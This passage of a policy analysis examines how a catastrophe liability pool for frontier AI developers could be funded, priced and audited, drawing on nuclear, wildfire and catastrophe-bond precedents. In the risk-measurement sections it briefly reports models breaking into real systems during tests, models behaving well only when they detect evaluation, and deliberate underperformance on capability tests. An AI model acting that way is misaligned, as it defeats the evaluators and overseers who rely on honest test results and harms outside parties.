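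This table shows how much of each loss would remain after the pool had paid. It leaves out interest, earlier claims on the pool, and anything the responsible developer and its insurers would pay first.

| Pool | Money available | Left from $20 billion | Left from $100 billion | Left from $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% levy for ten years, flat revenue | $20 billion | $0 | $80 billion | $980 billion |
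| 1% levy for ten years, revenue growing 20% a year | $52 billion | $0 | $48 billion | $948 billion |
| Three months' revenue, due at once | $50 billion | $0 | $50 billion | $950 billion |
| Same premium, if the largest member fails and the others can pay only half | $15 billion | $5 billion | $85 billion | $985 billion |

Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurability at about $20 billion, the smallest loss in the table. A pool would therefore add the most for losses between about $20 billion and $100 billion. The choice between these designs hardly matters for a $1 trillion loss.

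Charging members on their whole revenue would raise more. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, so 1% of its revenue would be twice the entire levy above. But Alphabet would then owe about five times as much as Anthropic, mostly because of its advertising revenue.

### Could the responsible developer pay by itself?

Anthropic could pay for a $20 billion loss from cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its money on hand at $131 billion before its November IPO. The IPO raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The total is about $212 billion, more than any pool in the table.

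But Anthropic has promised much of this money to others. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and expects $451.6 billion of that to fall due by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, well above its current revenue. If a developer went bankrupt after a catastrophe, its suppliers and landlords would claim alongside the victims. A developer with $200 billion of assets that owed $100 billion to victims and $300 billion to other creditors of equal rank would pay them all 50 cents on the dollar. The victims would be $50 billion short, even though the developer's assets were twice what it owed them.

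OpenAI has less capacity to pay. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) cites unverified projections that the company will use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI is seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That valuation would help pay damages only if investors were still willing to buy the shares after a disaster.

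### Why would five members make a fragile pool?

The nuclear scheme spreads a loss over 95 reactors, but in the AI pool above, Anthropic alone would owe 40% of the money. If Anthropic caused the catastrophe and went bankrupt, the pool would collect only about $30 billion of the promised $50 billion, even if every other company paid in full.

The other members would probably be in financial trouble too. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt its own business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Trout cites a precedent from nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies uninvolved in the accident. If governments suspended frontier models while they investigated, members would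 lose income just as the pool billed them. If their revenue halved, the remaining $30 billion might fall to $15 billion, as shown in the last row of the table.

Members also depend on one another as customers. Anthropic has committed to buy about $121.3 billion of cloud computing from Google. If Anthropic failed, Google would owe its premium and also lose one of its largest customers.

Shares are an even less reliable source of money. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares rose to $114.99 and then fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon, cutting the company's value by more than $300 billion in a few hours with no bad news about its models. A member that planned to pay its premium by selling shares would have to sell them after a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues note that leading AI companies account for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared, so a crash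 in AI shares would also hurt the investments of insurers that had never sold an AI policy.

The last row may be too pessimistic, for two reasons. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and could keep paying if AI sales collapsed. Customers might also switch from the developer responsible for the loss to its rivals, raising the rivals' revenue. That seems likely after a fault in one company's product, but much less likely after a disaster that made people afraid of AI itself.

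### Is it better to save the money or promise it?

A reserve saved in advance and invested in government bonds would still exist if every developer went bankrupt on the same day. It would also pay victims immediately, whereas with retrospective premiums the pool would first have to bill its members, resolve any disputes and collect the money.

A large reserve takes years to build. With $2 billion coming in annually, a pool that opened in 2027 would have $6 billion by the end of 2029. AI is changing so quickly that the greatest danger may come before the reserve is large. Members also give up the use of the money. If their investors expect a return of 10% and the reserve earns 4%, holding $50 billion costs the industry $3 billion a year. A large reserve also attracts politicians who want the money for other purposes, as when senators wanted to use a higher oil spill levy to offset Medicaid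 spending.

Companies prefer to promise payment after a disaster because the promise costs them almost nothing until one happens, which may also be why it changes their behavior so little. Trout observes that US nuclear operators had owed retrospective premiums since 1975 but set up their mutual and their inspection body only after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance. He takes this as a sign that liability for one another's accidents isn't enough to make firms police each other. However, this is only one case, and the shock of the accident would explain the timing just as well.

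A pool can make its members' promises to pay more reliable by requiring collateral. Each member could put part of the premium it might later owe in a trust, or get a bank to guarantee it. The bank would then have a reason to assess the member's risk, but a large enough shock might leave the bank short of money too.

Members could also pay a lump sum at the start. Anthropic and SpaceX together raised about $156 billion when they went public in 2026. Contributing 5% of that would have given a pool $7.8 billion, nearly as much as the levy would raise in four years.

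### How has California's three-company wildfire pool held up?

California's Wildfire Fund is a pool with very few members. Under state law, an electricity company can owe compensation for property damage from fires its equipment starts, even if it wasn't careless. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing more than $30 billion of wildfire liabilities. That July, the legislature passed AB 1054, which created the fund.

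The fund was meant to reach $21 billion. Customers of the state's three big investor-owned electricity companies provide half through a charge on their bills. Shareholders provide the other half, $7.5 billion at the start and $300 million a year for ten years. PG&E's share of the shareholders' half was 64.2%, Southern California Edison's 31.5%, and San Diego Gas & Electric's 4.3%. The state lent the fund $2 billion so it could pay claims early on.

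Each company must cover roughly the first $1 billion of claims from a year's fires, usually through insurance, and the fund pays the rest. The company must repay the fund only if the state's utility regulator later finds that it did not act prudently, and repayment is capped at 20% of the equity it has invested in its power lines and related equipment. The cap doesn't apply if the company showed conscious or wilful disregard for people's safety, or had no valid safety certificate from the state. The regulator also starts by presuming that a company with a certificate acted prudently.

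The Eaton fire severely strained this design. It started on January 7, 2025, killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings in and around Altadena, near Los Angeles. Suspicion soon fell on Edison's transmission lines. The fund then held roughly $13 billion, and officials feared that this one fire could exhaust it. Edison's parent company lost about a quarter of its market value within a week. PG&E has no lines near Altadena, but its shares fell too, partly because investors worried that the fund would be empty when PG&E next needed it.

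Edison's repayment cap is about $4 billion. If the fund paid $13 billion of claims and the regulator found that Edison had been imprudent, Edison would repay $4 billion and the other contributors would bear the remaining $9 billion. The rule gives a company a far larger financial stake in its own conduct than a flat levy would, but once its repayments reach the cap, further losses from ordinary carelessness cost it nothing more.

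In September 2025 the legislature added up to $18 billion through another law, SB 254. Customers are to pay half of this between 2036 and 2045. Shareholders are to pay $5.1 billion in yearly instalments from 2029, and up to $3.9 billion more if the fund's administrator asks for it. Almost none of the added money had therefore been paid in by 2026. The addition also covers only fires that started after the law took effect, which excludes the Eaton fire. If Eaton claims exhaust the original fund, Edison can borrow to pay the rest, and its customers may have to repay the debt through their bills.

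California's wildfire fund holds together mainly because utility customers can't easily leave, and an AI pool would lack that advantage. Households in Altadena can't easily buy electricity from a company outside the fund, so the state can count on their payments until 2045. A business that dislikes a surcharge on its AI model, however, can switch to a foreign or open-weight one. The utilities in the wildfire fund also serve separate territories and don't compete for customers, which makes it easier for them to support a shared fund.

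### How would a catastrophe bond work for AI?

A catastrophe bond lets a developer rent money from investors instead of saving its own. Under the plan from AI Frontiers, it would work like this:

1. The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to hold the bond's money.
2. Investors such as hedge funds buy the bond, and the vehicle keeps their cash in safe assets.
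3. The developer pays the investors interest every year. Part of the rate depends on an independent score of the developer's safety practices.
4. If a disaster defined in the contract occurs, the vehicle releases some or all of the money to pay claims, and the investors lose it.
5. If the bond reaches the end of its term without such a disaster, the investors get their money back.

The cash is already in the vehicle, so the cover doesn't depend on any AI company surviving. This makes it expensive. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want an extra four to six times that amount for taking the risk:

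Yearly cost = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the cover

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 0.5% of a $100 billion loss. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if investors came to trust the safety scores and regulators made cover compulsory.

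At these prices, the $2 billion a year from a 1% levy would buy between $14 billion and $20 billion of bond cover from the first day, if investors would sell that much. After ten years without a disaster, the pool would have spent $20 billion and have none of it left, whereas a reserve would still hold the money. Bonds therefore make most sense in the early years, while a reserve is still small.

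Investors probably would not sell anything like $20 billion of cover. Ordinary catastrophe bonds appeal to them largely because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. An AI disaster would probably also hit technology shares, so investors would lose on both the bonds and their shares. AI Frontiers suggests they could bet against technology shares to protect themselves, but that adds to the cost.

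Investors also know much less than developers about what the models can do. AI Frontiers argues that the bond's price would reveal how dangerous investors think a company is, and that a bond nobody would buy at a plausible price would be a warning. But investors could equally refuse to buy because they didn't understand the contract. Trout and colleagues also object that bonds can't replace audits and underwriting, because somebody has to assess the risk before the bond goes on sale.

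### Why might the state pay without having promised to?

California's legislature hadn't promised to help electricity companies with wildfire claims before 2019. It helped them because the state needed them to keep running, and it helped them again after the Eaton fire. People and firms that expect help after a disaster do less to avoid one, a problem economists call charity hazard.

Trout thinks this will affect frontier AI only if a disaster is big enough to force an emergency response and the industry matters so much to the economy or national security that the government can't let it shrink. He thinks the risks that experts warn about already meet the first condition, and that the second is increasingly likely to be met. The developers' suppliers would add to the pressure on the government. If Anthropic couldn't honour $900.9 billion of commitments, the companies building its data centres,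 and their lenders, would have good reason to ask for a rescue.

A government could rescue an AI developer with a cheap loan, a generous contract, or emergency teams that contain the damage free of charge, as well as with a payment after bankruptcy. Relief paid directly to victims also helps the developer if it reduces what they claim in court.

Expecting a government rescue can by itself make a firm less careful. The invented firm used earlier to illustrate moral hazard had $4 billion of assets and, without a pool, a 1 in 800 chance of disaster each year. Suppose its owners think there is a 50% chance that the government would save the company and leave their shares intact. Their expected loss from a disaster falls from $4 billion to $2 billion, and the same formula puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 400, double what it was, even though the government has neither promised a rescue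 nor charged for one. Lenders who expect a rescue also have less reason to check the firm carefully before they lend.

There is little evidence that the government would rescue AI companies. Trout looked briefly at Deepwater Horizon and found that BP got little charity, although it relied on government emergency services that it later paid for. He also notes that a disaster could turn the public against the industry, in which case the government might punish developers instead of rescuing them. Founders who expect punishment have good reason to be careful, but founders tend to be optimists and may expect a rescue.

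### Should the state give its guarantee away, sell it or lend?

Suppose the industry pool covers the first $50 billion of a catastrophe and the state covers the next $50 billion. If there is a 1 in 500 chance each year of a $100 billion loss, which would use up both layers, the state's expected cost is $100 million a year. The state could offer this cover on four kinds of terms.

| Terms | What members pay beforehand | What happens afterwards | Who bears most of the $50 billion |
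|---|---|---|---|
| Free guarantee | Nothing | The state pays | Taxpayers |
| Guarantee for a fee | $100 million a year, plus any margin | The state pays | Taxpayers, less the fees |
| Loan to the pool | Nothing | Members repay $3.7 billion a year for 20 years, at 4% interest | Surviving members |
| Recoupment | Nothing | A 3% surcharge on AI sales raises $6 billion a year for more than eight years | AI companies' customers |

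A free government guarantee is the easiest kind to pass, but it is also the hardest to defend because pool members pay nothing for a benefit worth $100 million a year.

A fee corrects that, but it wouldn't raise enough to pay for the disaster. Twenty years of fees at this rate would bring in $2 billion, 4% of what the state might owe. The right fee is also very uncertain. If the true annual chance were 1 in 100, it should be $500 million a year. Governments can avoid estimating the chance by charging a share of the pool's income, as the British Treasury does with Pool Re, but then the fee may have little to do with the risk.

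With a loan, the industry bears the whole cost and the state only supplies cash quickly. This works if the pool's members recover. Repayments would take 1.8% of their present revenue, or 3.7% if revenue had halved. A company founded after the disaster would owe nothing, so it could undercut the members.

Recoupment reaches new companies because it is charged on all sales, including theirs. Customers of the most careful developer also pay the same rate as everyone else. The amount the state can recover is limited, since at $6 billion a year it would need about 83 years to recover $500 billion, even without interest.

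The sensible terms therefore depend on the size of the loss. A state could recoup its payments for losses that the industry can repay within about ten years, and sell a guarantee for a fixed amount above that. The US terrorism programme already recoups payments for the lower layer, but it provides the upper layer without charge.

The state might do better to lend to the victims of a disaster that stops business without destroying much, such as a long failure of a leading model. Schernberg reaches a similar conclusion about pandemics. She thinks a public scheme for lost trade could at best give smaller businesses quick access to cash, limited in amount and duration, while insurers handled the paperwork and bore only a small share of the risk.

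### What could the state require in return?

A government has the most bargaining power before it agrees to a backstop. Trout and colleagues want security requirements and disclosure in return for one, and suggest that members' premiums could also pay for programmes to manage disruption from AI. The state could also fix weaknesses in the pool, for instance by making members post collateral for their retrospective premiums, or by changing the law so that victims rank ahead of a developer's suppliers in bankruptcy. With the legal change, victims in the example above would have received their full $100 billion instead of half. Suppliers would also have more reason to care about the developer's safety, because more of their money would be at risk.

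Any guarantee should be short and renewable. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration in progress. A government that had fixed its terms for ten years based on 2026 models could be insuring something quite different by 2028. It could instead review the terms every year and whenever a developer crossed a threshold like this one.

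These conditions have little effect if the state is unwilling to withdraw the cover. A developer that many businesses and government agencies depend on may guess that the state won't do so. Smaller penalties, such as a higher fee or a larger retention, are more believable because officials could impose them without shutting a developer down.

### The case for no guarantee

One argument against a state guarantee is that a lack of insurance is useful information. If investors, insurers and rival developers all refuse to cover a model at any reasonable price, perhaps nobody should release it. A guarantee would remove this obstacle to release without making the model safer.

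After a $1 trillion loss, the pools in the table would leave the state to cover about $950 billion or more, roughly $7,000 for every American household. Schernberg advises governments to avoid open-ended guarantees, and to reduce the risk and strengthen private insurance before they take on any layer of losses. The US flood insurance programme, now deep in debt, shows how hard it is for a government to withdraw cover once people rely on it.

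The main reply, from Trout and colleagues, is that the state would end up paying anyway, but without having collected a fee or set conditions.

That reply is strong for victims, because no elected government is likely to leave thousands of injured people with nothing when a company runs out of money. It is weaker for shareholders and lenders, because a government can let them lose their money while a court-appointed manager keeps essential services running. A law could promise victims compensation up to a fixed total and state in advance that shareholders will lose everything before public money goes into the company. A government might still rescue shareholders in a real crisis, but a promise not to rescue them is easier to keep than a promise to help nobody.

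## How could contributions keep each AI firm's reason to reduce risk?

An AI firm in a pool will pay for a precaution if it cuts the firm's own bills by more than the precaution costs. A flat levy usually doesn't create this incentive, and splitting each loss equally among the members may not either. A contribution that falls as the firm becomes safer can create it, but only if the pool can measure the firm's risk reasonably well. If the pool can't, it can still require specific precautions and recover money from members that skip them.

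### One firm under four arrangements

Suppose a firm with $60 billion of assets has a 0.2% chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. A safety programme that costs $80 million a year would cut the chance to 0.1%. Society would gain

(0.2% − 0.1%) × $200 billion = $200 million a year

The firm's own gain from the programme depends on how much it would lose in the accident. The programme removes a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of the accident, so for every $1 billion the firm would lose, it saves an average of $1 million a year.

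On its own, the firm can lose only its $60 billion, so the programme is worth $60 million a year to it. The firm doesn't fund the programme because it would cost $80 million.

Suppose the firm joins a pool with four similar firms. It pays a flat levy and bears the first $10 billion of any loss it causes, while the pool pays victims the other $190 billion. The levy is the same with or without the programme, so the programme saves the firm money only by reducing what it expects to pay towards that first $10 billion. The firm's gain falls to $10 million.

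The members could instead split the $190 billion equally after the accident, at $38 billion each. The firm responsible would then lose $48 billion in total, and the programme would be worth $48 million a year to it, which still isn't enough. The firm would also owe $38 billion whenever a rival had an accident. If each of the four rivals has a 0.2% chance of an accident each year, the firm would owe an average of 4 × 0.2% × $38 billion, or $304 million a year. It could survive one $38 billion bill but not two in quick succession.

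Finally, suppose the members pay in advance, and each contribution reflects 40% of any change in the firm's expected loss above its retention. This expected loss is 0.2% × $190 billion, or $380 million a year, and the programme halves it. The contribution therefore falls by 40% of $190 million, or $76 million. With the $10 million from the retention, the firm gains $86 million, which is $6 million more than the programme costs, so it runs the programme.

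| Arrangement | Firm's yearly gain from the programme | Does it spend $80 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No pool | $60 million | No |
| Flat levy, $10 billion retention | $10 million | No |
| $10 billion retention, plus one-fifth of the rest | $48 million | No |
| $10 billion retention, plus a contribution that reflects 40% of the change in expected loss | $86 million | Yes |

If the firm's contribution started at the full $380 million, the $76 million saving would be a 20% discount. Insurers already offer discounts of that size. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and that cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security. But a typical single-reactor site pays $1.1 million for liability cover, and 40% of that is only $440,000. The AI discount is large enough to matter only because the pool charges for the whole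 $200 billion of harm.

A real pool couldn't pay nearly $190 billion. Suppose it stopped paying at $60 billion, and the law shielded the firm from claims above that. If the contribution reflected only the pool's payments, the programme would reduce the contribution by just $20 million. The firm would gain only $30 million in total, so it would refuse to fund the programme. The contribution therefore has to reflect the harm that the pool won't pay for as well. The pool could pass the extra money to the state as a fee for its guarantee. In AI Frontiers, Weil notes a similar weakness in ordinary insurance, where extreme risks barely affect premiums because the insurer couldn't pay for such a disaster either.

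Although the table doesn't show it, splitting losses equally gives members good reason to vote for a rule that makes everyone run the programme, which none of them would do voluntarily. If all five firms ran it, each would spend $80 million and gain $200 million, of which $48 million would come from its own programme and $152 million from its rivals'. Without a pool, the same agreement would be worth only $60 million to each.

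The example leaves out future profits and reputation, which would make the firm more careful, and the hope of a government rescue, which would make it less careful. It covers only one size of disaster and assumes that the pool knows the probabilities. It also treats the $80 million as the programme's only cost. If a precaution delayed a new model and cost a firm with $80 billion of revenue 1% of a year's sales, the firm would lose $800 million. Society would lose less, because rivals might pick up many of those sales, but the firm would base its decision on the full $800 million. A discount of $76 million would therefore do little to slow a race to release new models.

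### What should the pool charge for?

What the pool measures determines how closely a firm's contribution reflects its risk. Nobody has yet charged AI developers for a catastrophe pool, so the ratings in this table are judgements.

| Basis of the levy | How well it tracks catastrophic risk | How a firm could manipulate it | Effect on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Loosely, and it misses free and unreleased models | Book AI income under other products | Light |
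| Computing power used in training | Fairly well, but less so as training becomes more efficient | Split up a training run or under-report it | Light, especially with a minimum threshold |
| Model capability | Well for the size of the worst disaster | Make the model do badly in tests | Heavy for a small firm with a powerful model |
| Amount of use | Well for common failures, badly for a single terrible misuse | Undercount use, especially internal use | Light |
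| Incident record | Badly, because catastrophes are so rare | Hide incidents | Erratic, since one incident could dominate |
| Audited safeguards | Best for care, if the safeguards work | Satisfy the auditor on paper | Heavy, because audits have fixed costs |

Revenue is the easiest measure to collect, but Trout and colleagues call it crude, because a firm that occasionally uses AI to summarise documents poses much less risk than one running many AI customer service agents. They would rather measure use directly, for example by counting the requests sent to a model or the words it processes. For developers, that count would have to include internal use. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a levy on sales or customers' use would have missed the activity that caused the harm.

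*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) suggests dividing a failed developer's unpaid damages among its rivals with a formula based on computing power, AI revenue and parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model). Friedman wants the formula to reward firms for becoming safer, but all three inputs measure size, so a firm could reduce its share only by shrinking. The firm in the example would get no credit for its $80 million programme. Friedman also acknowledges that a rule based on a fixed parameter count could become outdated as new designs reach dangerous abilities at smaller sizes.

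Charging by size could still discourage firms from deploying models too widely, as Trout argues, but the pool would need something else to reward care.

A pool that raised a firm's contribution after every incident it disclosed, as car insurers raise premiums after a crash, would give the firm a reason to stay silent. A car insurer usually hears about a crash from the other driver, but AI incidents can go unnoticed outside the company. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public learned of the hacking incidents in July 2026 only because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose them. The pool would do better to charge nothing for an incident that a firm reported promptly and a great deal for one that it concealed.

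The most workable contribution would combine several measures. Trout and colleagues sketch a formula of this kind for businesses that use AI agents:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system design × sector × shared-failure loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Exposure means the amount of use, and the shared-failure loading covers the chance that one fault hits many customers at once. A developers' pool could base its basic charge on capability and exposure, and its discount on tested safeguards. It could exempt firms whose models fall below a capability threshold and use the general levy to pay for small members' audits. But the formula multiplies its terms, so an error in one affects the whole premium. For example, a probability estimate that is ten times too low makes the premium ten times too low.

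### Can anyone measure a developer's risk?

Insurers have sometimes estimated the risk of rare disasters well with little data. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that nuclear insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor each year, which proved roughly right. A government report at the time put it at 1 in 20,000. Trout adds that AI is easier to test than a reactor because experts can cheaply attack a working model to see how it fails (red teaming).

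That precedent supports estimating risk for the whole industry more than comparing risk between firms, and a risk-rated pool needs to do both. If the pool in the example correctly estimated that the programme halved the risk, but put the risk at a tenth of its true size, the contribution would fall by $7.6 million instead of $76 million, and the firm would not spend money on the programme.

Testing a model gives only partial evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain "notoriously difficult" to build. Participants in a February 2026 workshop described one reason in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* (2026). A typical evaluation uses a handful of prompts, but some failures appear only after hundreds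 of exchanges with a model. Krywko (2026) also warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Some models can also recognise signs that they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could earn its developer a discount while remaining dangerous in ordinary use. A model can also mistake real systems for part of a test, as when Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during what was meant to be an exercise. Evaluators therefore need to examine how a model behaves in real work as well as in tests.

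Evaluators need access to a developer's records, staff and internal systems to judge how dangerous its models are. METR has this kind of access in its investigation at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. Trout and colleagues want insurers to offer meaningfully lower premiums to firms that let evaluators look deeper, though they recognise that access creates security risks and extra work. Weil similarly expects insurers to charge more when a system is hard to assess, which he calls a tax on opacity. Tying contributions to access is one of the more practical ideas for a pool, because the pool can check whether a firm has opened its records even when it can't tell how dangerous the firm's models are.

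An imperfect measure can do harm if it is easy to satisfy. Suppose the firm could earn the same $76 million discount with $5 million of paperwork that made nothing safer. A firm that considered only money would choose the paperwork, because it would come out $71 million ahead, compared with $6 million for the real programme.

A pool can therefore probably set a few broad price bands, based on the scale of a firm's work, the access it gives evaluators and the safeguards that inspectors can test themselves. Nobody can yet rank developers precisely by their chance of causing a catastrophe. A pool would be unwise to rely on the 40% in the example, and needs other ways to keep its members careful.

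### Retentions, conditions and recovery

A higher retention makes accurate pricing less important. With a $10 billion retention, the firm will run the programme only if its contribution reflects at least 37% of the change in expected loss. That minimum falls to 25% with a $40 billion retention, and to 14% if the firm has to lose its entire $60 billion first.

Friedman generally favours that last rule, but he would consider an exception for a developer whose failure could make everyone less safe, perhaps because it was close to a safety breakthrough or because a less scrupulous company might buy its technology. Every large developer could make that argument about itself. If officials could grant such exceptions after a disaster, firms would expect them, and the retention would give firms much less reason to reduce risk.

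The pool could also require particular precautions. Weil suggests that insurers concentrate on security against model theft, containment during testing and close monitoring of AI agents, which he thinks would reduce extreme risks as well as ordinary ones. Trout and colleagues describe how an insurer might enforce such conditions on businesses that use AI agents. Auditors would inspect each firm, give it time to fix any problems, and inspect it again. They would repeat the technical tests every few months and the full audit every year. A firm that didn't fix its problems would pay more or lose its cover at renewal.

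Someone other than the pool's members should probably set the minimum standard. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to judge a firm's care against normal industry practice. Trout warns that a monopoly insurer could therefore reduce claims by keeping that practice lax. A mutual owned by AI developers would have the same incentive. Strict liability removes it, because a firm then owes damages regardless of how careful its competitors are.

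Conditions become much more powerful if a member loses its protection for breaking them. US oil companies can lose their liability cap this way. An AI pool could pay the victims first, then recover as much as possible from a member that had broken a specific rule.

Suppose the rule requires the $80 million programme. A firm that complies has a 0.1% chance of losing its $10 billion retention, an expected cost of $10 million a year. A firm that doesn't comply has a 0.2% chance of losing all $60 billion, an expected cost of $120 million a year. Complying cuts the firm's expected cost by $110 million a year, so it spends the $80 million even though its levy is flat.

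The threat works only if the firm thinks the pool has more than a 70% chance of recovering its money. At 50%, complying is worth only $60 million to the firm, so it skips the programme. The rules should therefore cover things that investigators can check afterwards, such as whether the firm isolated its test systems and kept complete logs, because a general ban on recklessness would be easier to dispute in court.

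The money might also be gone by then, since a failed developer would owe its suppliers as well. Friedman suggests treating the other firms' payments as loans that the responsible firm must repay over time. If that firm survived, repayments could come from its future profits as well as its present assets. Collateral posted in advance would be safer if the firm failed.

### Could a pool expel a member?

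A mutual could expel a member that kept breaking its rules, but Trout notes that it couldn't do so arbitrarily, because insurers' antitrust exemption doesn't cover boycotts. An expelled developer could argue that its competitors had used safety as an excuse to drive it out. Published standards, a chance to fix the problem and an appeal to someone independent of the members would weaken that argument.

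Expulsion alone could make the public less safe. The firm in the example would not run the programme, as in the first row of the table, and its victims would lose the pool's protection. Expulsion is a real threat only if the law bars frontier developers from operating without cover. Even then, the pool may hesitate to shut down a company that millions of people rely on.

Refusing to cover a firm's next model would be a more believable penalty. Weil proposes that insurers reassess a developer before it starts a major new training run, before it releases a model's weights for anyone to download, or when a model's abilities go beyond those already evaluated. A pool could withhold cover at any of these points while still covering harm caused by the firm's existing models. The government could also penalise firms whose disasters make their rivals pay, and Friedman suggests restricting their access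 to public grants and regulatory safe harbours.

### Who should choose the inspectors?

For any of these tools to work, someone must establish what a developer is doing. Inspections by rivals' staff, which nuclear plants use, would be awkward for AI developers. Trout suggests that developers occasionally lend engineers to their mutual. This would give the mutual expertise, but borrowed engineers shouldn't inspect the company they plan to return to, or its closest rival.

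Outside verifiers could assess each firm's risk. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed verifiers. OpenAI has endorsed the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

Weil objects to letting developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them. He compares these organisations with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had a reason to be lenient because securities issuers could take their business elsewhere. In the example, a favourable audit would save the firm $76 million a year, which would give it a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor.

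A developer has less reason to exceed a certificate's requirements if the certificate also limits its liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification that would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. A California bill, SB 813, would also have given certified developers some protection, but it failed in 2026. Weil argues that a firm with this protection would do only what it needed to keep the certificate.

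Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that the government could revoke the licence of any that were too lenient. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also calls for rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. It criticises an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors without these protections. Fathom's workshop report argues that competition between verifiers drives a "race to the top".

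Weil answers that a government would need expertise to spot lenient verifiers, and that it hires verifiers because it lacks that expertise. This is a serious problem, but he probably overstates it. Officials could compare verifiers' results and re-examine a small sample of their audits, which would take far fewer experts than auditing every developer.

Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield add that licensed verifiers would give insurers a trusted basis for judging catastrophic risk. They compare this with financial audits, but companies generally choose and pay their auditors too, so the comparison doesn't resolve Weil's objection.

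Weil would have insurers assess each firm's risk, because they lose money if they misjudge it. He cites as a precedent Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with support from fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but he thinks this still works because a faulty product would usually hurt the people who buy it. An AI disaster, however, could injure people who had never bought anything from the developer.

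This argument is strongest for losses that an insurer could pay. Weil concedes that for the most extreme disasters an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and add public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. A catastrophe pool would need the same safeguards, because its losses would stop at its payout cap.

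Another solution is to have someone else assign auditors, so that developers can't choose lenient ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, funded by industry fees. The fee scheme would be voluntary, but a pool could make taking part a condition of membership. The pool could also withhold part of each auditor's fee for several years and cancel it if an incident revealed a fault that the audit should have caught, so that auditors too would lose money by being lenient.
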